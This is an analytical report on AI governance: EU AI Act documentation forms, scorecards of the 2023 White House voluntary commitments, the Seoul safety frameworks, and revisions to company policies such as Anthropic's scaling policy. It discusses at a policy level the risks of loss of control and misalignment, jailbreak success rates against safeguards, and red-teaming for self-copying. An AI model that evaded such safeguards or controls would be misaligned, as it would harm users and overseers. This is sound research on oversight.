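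| | Model Documentation Form | Public summary of training content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main fields | Architecture and size, release dates, licence, intended uses, training process, data sources, computing power, energy use | Types and rough amounts of data, large public datasets, most-scraped websites, use of customers' data and AI-generated data, steps to respect copyright and remove illegal content |
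| Who sees it | Companies building on the model receive some fields, while the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request others | Anyone |
| What a reader could check | Officials can ask follow-up questions, and customers can compare some fields with how the model behaves | A website's owner can look for its name on the list |

The form has fields for much of what companies left out of their system cards. Companies give most of this information only to officials who ask for it, so outsiders can't judge how well they fill in those fields. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 and xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, so neither promised to use the form. The Act's underlying duty still applies to both. The Act lets the Commission fine developers over these duties only from August 2026, a year after the duties began.

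The public summary is deliberately vague because developers regard their choice of data as a trade secret. It gives the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (pieces of words), a ten-thousandfold range. Developers must list only the top tenth of the websites they scraped, by volume of content, and small companies can list fewer. An author whose website is not listed therefore learns little about whether it was scraped.

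Neither form does much about the more serious dangers of AI. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights, although its section on illegal content does describe a safeguard. The Model Documentation Form's fields on intended uses could stop a hospital from building on an unsuitable model, much as the original model cards were meant to. Neither form has a field for how often a model helps with dangerous requests. Separate safety duties cover this, but only for models the Act treats as posing systemic risk, which it identifies mainly by computing power.

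### What paperwork costs the people who do it

Officials can check a document quickly, but someone has to write it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied this compliance work at a start-up that makes AI software for industrial training. In November 2025, eight staff members, most of them engineers, spent 90 minutes on 14 of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as logging and human oversight. The exercise did not cover the forms for general-purpose models. The staff worked out how they would meet each requirement and charted it by effort and impact.

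Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management fell in the chart's high-effort, low-impact corner, labeled the "Money Pit". The developers thought technical documentation had "negligible" benefits beyond compliance, and they worried about keeping it up to date. They already looked for risks when debugging and reviewing code, and they saw formal risk management as something for auditors. Part of the difficulty was uncertainty about the rules. Eighteen months after the Act became law, the simplified documentation template it promised to small companies still did not exist.

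Logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, also took a lot of effort, but the staff rated its impact as high. Customers' error reports had often been incomplete, and with logs the engineers could see exactly what had happened. Telling users they were dealing with an AI took little effort and scored well too, mostly because the product already did it.

One workshop at one company is slim evidence. The company's own AI governance officer ran it and is the paper's first author, and its products were not in the high-risk category, so the staff were rating duties that did not yet bind them. They also judged impact from a developer's position. A document that is useless to the person who wrote it may be what an investigator needs after an accident, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside oversight requires evidence of this kind. Still, the ratings suggest that an easily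 checked requirement can take a company considerable effort to meet. Seven of the eight participants agreed that governance work competed with product quality for time and resources, and at a company this small, drawing a diagram for auditors takes time away from finding faults.

### What large companies say about their risks

Companies say even less without a form. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each one acknowledged. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, and they estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge none.

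The study credited a company for recognising that a risk existed or was relevant, whether or not the company described any response, so despite its title it did not measure mitigation. The number of companies that have reduced a risk could be much lower than the number that publicly recognised one. It could also be higher, since a company may manage a risk without mentioning it in public. Saeri and colleagues recommend asking companies to state which risks they face and which mitigations address them, so that outsiders can connect the two.

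Among companies in the sample that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Companies may find discrimination easier to discuss because it is already illegal in many places and has familiar measures such as the impact ratio. Companies were no more likely to mention a risk when experts judged them especially responsible for dealing with it. The sample does not include OpenAI or Anthropic because neither was listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew it up.

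### When publishing a number changed behaviour

In some industries, companies have made real changes after being required to disclose information. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British companies that had to start reporting their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. These companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies.

The best-known American example is the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but the law does not limit the amount. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen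 found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. By the late 1990s, total reported releases of the chemicals originally listed had fallen by nearly half.

Some of that fall reflected changes in reporting rather than in pollution. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories dropping below the reporting threshold. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) found that large cuts reported by companies did not always match readings from government air monitors. Stricter pollution laws also came into force during the same years. The inventory probably did reduce pollution, but by less than the reported decline.

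Later research undercut the evidence that restaurant hygiene grades reduce illness. For years they had seemed an even clearer success, and were a standard example of disclosure working. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, that customers paid attention to the grades, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Using better data, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) found the same apparent improvement in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades appeared, so illness would have fallen anyway.

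Inspection scores did rise, but the evidence that fewer people fell ill did not hold up. Restaurants may have improved the things that inspectors look at without improving the things that make customers sick, or the benefit may have been too small to detect. Researchers could test whether the grades improved health because they had data on hospital admissions, which did not affect a restaurant's grade. Air monitors provided the same kind of independent measure for the chemical inventory. New York's hiring law has no such measure, and Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor.

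The chemical inventory had several advantages over the hiring law. Its figures measured the pollution itself, in pounds, and went into one public database, where a reporter could rank every factory in a county. Investors and neighbours could put pressure on the worst polluters, whose managers could change a process or a solvent. A factory could avoid reporting by staying under the threshold, but an inspector could verify the quantities. New York has no central collection of audits, and an employer's duty to publish depends on how much weight it says it gives to a score. The students in Wright's study clicked through an average of 19 pages when looking for an audit report, and often didn't find one. A job seeker who did find one would see only a table of ratios with little explanation, and would probably apply anyway because they needed the job.

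## The White House voluntary commitments of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration asked AI companies for voluntary commitments because it had no law like New York City's or the European Union's to enforce. New York City can fine an employer that skips a bias audit, and the European Commission can fine a developer that ignores its documentation duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

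The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the text of the July commitments, called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### What the companies promised

The first of the eight commitments was to red-team new models, which means attacking them to find out what harm they could do. Company staff and outside experts would look for help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking ability, control of physical equipment, self-copying and bias. The companies also promised to:

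- share information about dangers with each other and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it without the developer's safeguards)
- reward outsiders who report faults
- help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, for example with watermarks
- publish a report on each significant new model
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
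- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

A company could keep some of these promises largely through public statements. The reporting promise mostly requires publishing a report, although someone has to run the tests it describes. The last two promises are so broad that a large technology company could point to work it was already doing. Sharing information starts with joining a forum, which requires little more than a signature, but telling a competitor or an official about a dangerous finding is a change in practice. Red-teaming, protecting weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and watermarking all require a company to work on its systems or change how it runs them.

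Only some of the eight commitments are direct safeguards. Protecting model weights is one, because it makes theft harder. Red-teaming finds hazards, but none of the commitments required a company to fix or delay a model if its red team found something alarming.

The text changed between the first round, in July, and the second, in September. The July promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then released. A company whose models trailed GPT-4 could have signed that version without promising anything about those models. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text, covered any new model more powerful than the company's own best. It also loosened the red-teaming promise, so that companies had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The exception is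 reasonable for an image generator, but it lets the company decide what is relevant.

### Thirty indicators for sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers assessed the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

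Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time. That is not very high for yes-or-no questions, since two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, and the whole team settled the disputed scores by discussion.

OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 52% in the paper's September 2025 revision, and Wang and colleagues gave 54% in the version for the conference proceedings. The September revision has these averages for each commitment:

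| Commitment | What keeping it mainly takes | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermarks and other labels | Building a tool | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publishing documents, some based on tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Having relevant work to point to | 55% |
| Information sharing | Joining a forum, then sharing private findings | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Running tests | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Having relevant work to point to | 35% |
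| Rewards for reporting faults | Running a programme for outsiders | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Controlling who can reach the weights | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives 17% for the security of model weights, with 11 companies at zero. These figures differ from those in the table of scores because of Palantir. The table gives it 100% by default because it does not appear to develop frontier models, while the abstract counts it as a zero.

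If companies put their effort into whatever is easiest to show, the commitments that need only a statement should score highest. The averages fit this prediction only loosely. Watermarking takes engineering and had the highest average, but eight companies got full marks because their flagship models don't make images or sound. Companies whose models do make them still averaged 84%. Google had built a watermark called SynthID, and Amazon stated that every image from its Nova model carried a watermark. Scores may have been high partly because the industry already had a shared technical standard for labelling content, so companies knew what to build.

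The promise to help with society's greatest challenges also goes against the prediction. The researchers gave no credit for commercial projects, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, even though the promise should have been easy to satisfy with a press release.

The evidence fits the prediction better within individual promises, where companies met the easy parts more often than the hard parts. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their new models. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps market them, and 15 listed prohibited uses. Five reported safety evaluations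 for severe dangers, and five reported the results of adversarial tests. Seven showed that their own staff red-teamed for the main kinds of risk, but only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every danger on the White House list.

The study scored the companies only once, so this gap is not evidence of drift. The scores also cannot show that the promises changed what companies did. Some points went to work already under way. Meta earned two for a climate partnership and a university course that it had announced in 2022, and the evidence for Salesforce's child-protection point dates from 2019. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 39% for the other ten companies. Membership alone was worth two of the 30 points, which accounts for part of the difference.

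### What a zero means

Stolen weights could do a lot of damage. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the head of the National Security Agency and other American officials had warned that China and other adversaries might try to steal leading companies' models. The study measured what companies disclosed about how they protect their weights, so a low score on this promise doesn't necessarily mean that the weights were poorly protected.

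Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, scored zero on all three indicators for weight security. It had stated publicly that only employees whose roles required it could access its cloud infrastructure. The researchers gave no point for this because restricting access to cloud infrastructure is not the same as restricting access to weights.

Suppose Cohere keeps its weights in locked storage that only five engineers can open, and doesn't disclose this because the details would help a thief. Or suppose 200 employees need cloud access for their work, and any of them could copy the weights onto a laptop. In both cases, Cohere's public statement would be true and its score would be zero.

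The other zeros are just as hard to interpret. IBM sells services for detecting insider threats and controlling access, but it had not clearly disclosed using them when training its Granite models. It would be odd if IBM didn't use its own products, but a scorer relying on public documents can't assume that it does. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started. Its zero probably matters less than Cohere's, because Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so a thief would gain little by stealing them after release.

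Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security, but this doesn't justify complete silence. Anthropic earned a point because its published policy indicated that it had an insider-risk programme, and a thief could learn almost nothing from that. At least one company met each of the three indicators, and Wang and colleagues argue that the others could probably disclose more without making their models less safe. They are probably right, but the public doesn't learn much from a sentence like Anthropic's either. If governments rewarded companies for their scores, a company could go from zero to 100% on weight security by publishing three such sentences, without changing who can copy its model weights.

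A company's silence is better evidence of inaction for some promises than for others. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report faults, works best if outsiders know about it, so a company with a good one has a strong reason to advertise it. The eight zeros for rewarding outsiders are therefore more worrying than the zeros for weight security. Still, Cohere scored zero despite having an invitation-only bounty, because it disclosed too little about it.

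### When a high score misleads

OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, based mainly on the system card for o1. A year after the first promises, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in one week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the Post. The Post's report could not affect OpenAI's score because the study excluded press reports and covered only the flagship model.

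OpenAI also got full marks for rewarding people who report faults, partly because the researchers found that its bounty covered problems with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, had told Transformer that the bounty excluded such problems. OpenAI may have changed the programme between the two assessments, but its score was based on a document from 2023, so at least one assessment was probably wrong about the bounty.

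Stein-Perlman thought that most companies were technically keeping most of the promises, though often weakly. The bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but he thought the companies still arguably complied because the commitment was so loosely worded. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said the companies had assembled "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. This fits Edelman's idea of symbolic compliance, although the companies' silence makes it hard to know how widespread it was.

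Companies' own assessments do not establish whether they kept their commitments. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information, citing documents about its models that it had already made public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

### Were they a useful first step?

Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good start because companies could adopt them faster than Congress could pass a law, and policymakers could see how possible rules worked in practice. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president for public policy, said they had become a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world. Chris Painter of the evaluation nonprofit METR accepted voluntary testing for now but thought that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth".

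Some evidence supports this view. In 2024, the companies that signed pledges in Seoul agreed to set out the levels of risk at which they would act, which the White House text had not required. That year the White House also obtained separate promises on sexual images made without consent, and gave companies such as Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms.

However, a prototype is useful only if someone records how it performs, and the White House set up no way to do that. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies what they had done to meet the commitments, and six replied. Wang and colleagues published the first comprehensive assessment in August 2025, two years after the first companies signed.

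The researchers made three recommendations for future promises. The text should specify each promise's goal and the evidence that would show a company had kept it. Promises should fit the company's role, since it makes little sense to ask a company that does not train models to protect model weights. Companies should also report publicly on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing, and explain what they changed because of the promise.

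Of the three, specifying the evidence in advance would probably help most. An outsider could check a promise to pay for jailbreak reports by submitting one, but a promise to "protect children" is too vague to check. The public reports would also be artifacts, and they would not solve the Cohere problem for weight security, because someone would still have to check inside the company who can access the stored weights.

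### After the change of administration

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies' promises were not part of that order and, as Wang and colleagues note, "were not undone". No federal body monitored compliance, so outsiders had to rely on the companies to say whether they still considered themselves bound.

Amazon said in an email, included in a file from the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, that it continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments". *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, March 2025) reported that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its site, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour them. Anthropic continues to publish a list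 of its safety practices, which it updated in July 2026. The list includes red-teaming, bug bounties and sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, and links these practices to later agreements such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

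## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to hold back dangerous models, which none of the White House commitments had required. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they included most of the leading American developers, along with Mistral of France, Zhipu of China (now Z.ai), Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

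Each company agreed to publish a *safety framework* by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on how the company will identify, measure and reduce severe risks from its models. Companies had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not do so. The full text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

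A company that keeps this promise stops the chain of harm before it starts, because nobody gets to use the dangerous model. None of the cards, forms or pledges in the earlier sections covers as much. But the promise is hard to check, because the company chooses the thresholds, tests the model and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. The text says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but not who should assess this.

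The text also lets companies change their "approaches" to the commitments, as long as they publish their reasons. Those approaches cover everything in the eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise in the fourth not to develop or deploy. Read literally, the text lets a company drop that promise, the most important one, and still comply by explaining why. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

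### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The evaluation nonprofit METR compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. When the first edition came out in August 2024, METR knew of three detailed frameworks with the promised elements, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, the month after the Paris deadline, it counted twelve. The Seoul commitments probably account for some of that increase.

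Four more companies had signed by then, for a total of 20. Ten of the original 16 published a framework, as did two of the later signatories, Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which is updated over time, lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the remaining two, IBM summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

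The total was still twelve in METR's December 2025 edition. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, finished collecting evidence in June 2026. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

Some of the published frameworks also did not cover the whole promise. METR's December comparison found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none, although the Seoul text allowed other kinds of threshold, such as estimated risk. Nine frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So ten months after the deadline, six of the 16 original signatories had a framework that covered both halves of the promise not to "develop or deploy".

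### If this indicator, then that safeguard

A good framework requires safeguards to reach a set level of effectiveness once a model reaches a set level of danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this structure in terms of two measurements. A *key risk indicator* measures how dangerous the model is, and a *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work.

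Suppose a company worries that its model could help amateurs break into hospital networks. It gives the model to 20 amateurs and asks them to break into a copy of a well-defended network. Its framework could contain this rule:

- If more than two of the 20 succeed, then professional testers must be able to trick the model into giving forbidden help in fewer than 1% of attempts.
- If the company can't get the rate below 1%, it doesn't release the model.

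An outsider with the test results could tell whether the company had followed this rule, but would find it much harder to judge whether the rule is strict enough. At a 1% success rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100), so the company might also need to ban accounts after a few suspicious requests. To choose sensible numbers, the company has to decide how much risk it will accept, such as a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage, and then work out how an attack would unfold.

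Stelling and colleagues found no framework with a measurable target like the 1% for safeguards against misuse. Most companies also used vague terms such as "meaningful uplift" to describe the level of ability they considered dangerous. OpenAI was a partial exception, because one of its thresholds for self-improving AI is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

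### What SaferAI found

For that assessment, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion, and "we may" scored lower than "we will".

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These percentages are low partly because the standard is very demanding. SaferAI's own researchers helped write it and describe it as aspirational. A fairer comparison is with a hypothetical company that adopted the best-scoring practice among its competitors for each criterion, which would score 54%.

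| Part of the framework | What it should contain | Median | All best practices combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | Known dangers, a search for new ones, and how each could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and the paired thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 20% | 75% |

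Companies did especially badly on unknown risks. Nine of the twelve scored zero for a process to discover risks not already on their lists, and the other three scored 10% or less. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk, but SaferAI gave the version it assessed no credit for one.

No company scored above 22% for defining its *risk tolerance*, the most risk it is willing to accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not state what probability of such harm it would accept, so a reader can't tell whether it would release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing it.

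The weakest safeguards, with a median score of 6%, were those against loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend and people cannot stop it. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. This may be an honest account of the field, since nobody has a proven method for preventing loss of control.

Immature science is a poor excuse for the gaps in governance. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero for internal audit, in which staff who don't manage a risk check the work of those who do. Large companies have long used internal auditors for their finances. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. These practices need no scientific breakthrough, so if immature science explained all the weaknesses, governance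 would be the strongest part of a typical framework. The last column of the table shows that most of these practices are already in use somewhere in the industry.

Some of the best practices may be easier to promise than to keep. G42 earned 90% for committing to annual external audits, and companies outside the five leading developers held the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to act on what they write. A company whose models are nowhere near a dangerous threshold also gives up little by promising to stop there. (SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall.)

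### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and more capable models needed higher levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

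Anthropic kept the promise in the next three versions but changed related rules. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also removed a sixfold safety margin, because Anthropic thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

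Version 2.2 followed in May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. Anthropic argued that, for biological weapons, the main danger was many people getting past the safeguards of a public model, and that few employees could steal one anyway. That is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards and had to start meeting it.

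Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues point out that this version already let Anthropic lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, made dependence on competitors the general rule. The new policy has one list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to use whatever others do, and a more ambitious list for the whole industry. Of the ambitious list, it states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A promise to delay remains in two situations:

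- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or greatly speed up top-level research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards.

Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Neither promise would require Anthropic to stop in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the scenario critics of the industry worry about most.

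### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

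Anthropic (2026), in a post explaining the change, also admitted that some of its original hopes had failed. It had expected governments and other companies to be persuaded to act once a model crossed a threshold. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards Anthropic might need in future were beyond any single company. The post cites a RAND report's judgment that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

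Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. The post rejects this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That rejection counts in the company's favour, because easy definitions would have been symbolic compliance that outsiders might not have noticed.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. The collective action problem was already known in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing. Since then, Anthropic had mainly learned that governments and competitors were not going to join it. Whether this justifies the change depends on what a pause by one leading company would do. The old promise was worth keeping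 if a pause would shame competitors or force governments to act, but not if competitors would simply take Anthropic's customers. Nobody has tried such a pause, so there is little evidence either way.

This is the clearest case so far of a company weakening its safety framework when revising it. In exchange, Anthropic mostly added documents. It must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must explain how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards fit together. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model that can automate or greatly accelerate top-level research and the public version leaves out important information. Such review is much better than checking that a report exists, but a Risk Report only describes a danger that a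 pause would prevent.

In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, including the classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The weakening affects future models that would need safeguards Anthropic does not yet have.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.4, a model meets the more serious of the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons if it can substitute for a world-leading specialist whom a team with expert support would otherwise have to recruit. The earlier wording referred to a model that can "significantly help" such a team. The new wording is more specific and probably easier to test. Models may also reach the new threshold later, because a model could help a team a great deal before it could replace such a specialist.

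### Other companies' revisions

xAI was one of two other companies that revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them. Its February 2025 draft committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. The final version, from August, drops the testing commitment and says only that xAI "may" notify law enforcement. It also omits the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

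The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework added manipulation and misalignment to the dangers it covers, but it is less precise. One threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had given doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example, and the new version refers only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils responsible for safety decisions with an "appropriate governance function". The new version lets the company consider how little risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

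Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for these changes. They note that a company might improve its internal practice while simplifying its public text, so a vaguer document doesn't prove that the company's models became more dangerous. But under the Seoul commitments, companies may revise their approach only if they publish their reasons. Anthropic made the most far-reaching change, but it did publish its reasons at length.

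### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, using 37 indicators that ranged from benchmark results to the treatment of whistleblowers.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks grade | Published a framework? |
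| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The four changes differ in how far they went and how well the index documents them. Anthropic made a firm promise conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, although Stelling and colleagues found that it still committed the company to halt development at its highest threshold. A reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" earlier pause commitments. The index gives little detail about Meta's retreat. Stelling and colleagues found a clear commitment to stop development in the version they assessed, but it applied only to a model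 that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta would not have to stop if a competitor's model could already do the same.

These conditions can weaken each other. Suppose each of three companies promises to be as careful as its least careful competitor. If one of them relaxes a safeguard, the other two may do the same without breaking their promises, and none of them has to restore it first. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board".

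By the time of the index, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. This support depended on several companies in several countries stopping together on terms that each could verify, and no company offered to stop first.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own controls. Both are fair reasons to be cautious about the grades. It is easier to verify that companies weakened their promises, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

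### Why a scorecard is also an artifact

A journalist or investor can use SaferAI's 18% and the institute's C+ without reading a safety framework. These scores are also measurable artifacts, and a company can improve its score without making its models safer.

SaferAI scored whether each framework contained a commitment but did not assess the commitment's quality. A company could score well for setting a precise threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an outside auditor who doesn't understand AI. SaferAI also scored the frameworks as written, without checking whether companies followed them. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

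As the 54% figure shows, a company with the median score could triple it by copying the best paragraphs from its competitors' frameworks, even if its engineers changed nothing. SaferAI also published suggestions for every company on every criterion, 780 in all, which a company could use to become safer or only to raise its score. This is difficult to avoid, because any rubric clear enough to guide real improvements also shows companies what to write.

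The index also covers test results and reported incidents, so rewriting a framework would raise a company's grade less. The institute still relies mainly on public information and assumes that companies' official reports are true. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety frameworks but got a D- in that category, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

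The grades can also fail to reflect the most important change. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after it gave up its unilateral promise to pause, and it still had the best grade for safety frameworks. This is defensible because its framework is more detailed than the others, but someone who followed only the grades would have missed the change. Small differences between grades also mean little. The institute's results table lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C, while the text of the same report lists it as a C+.

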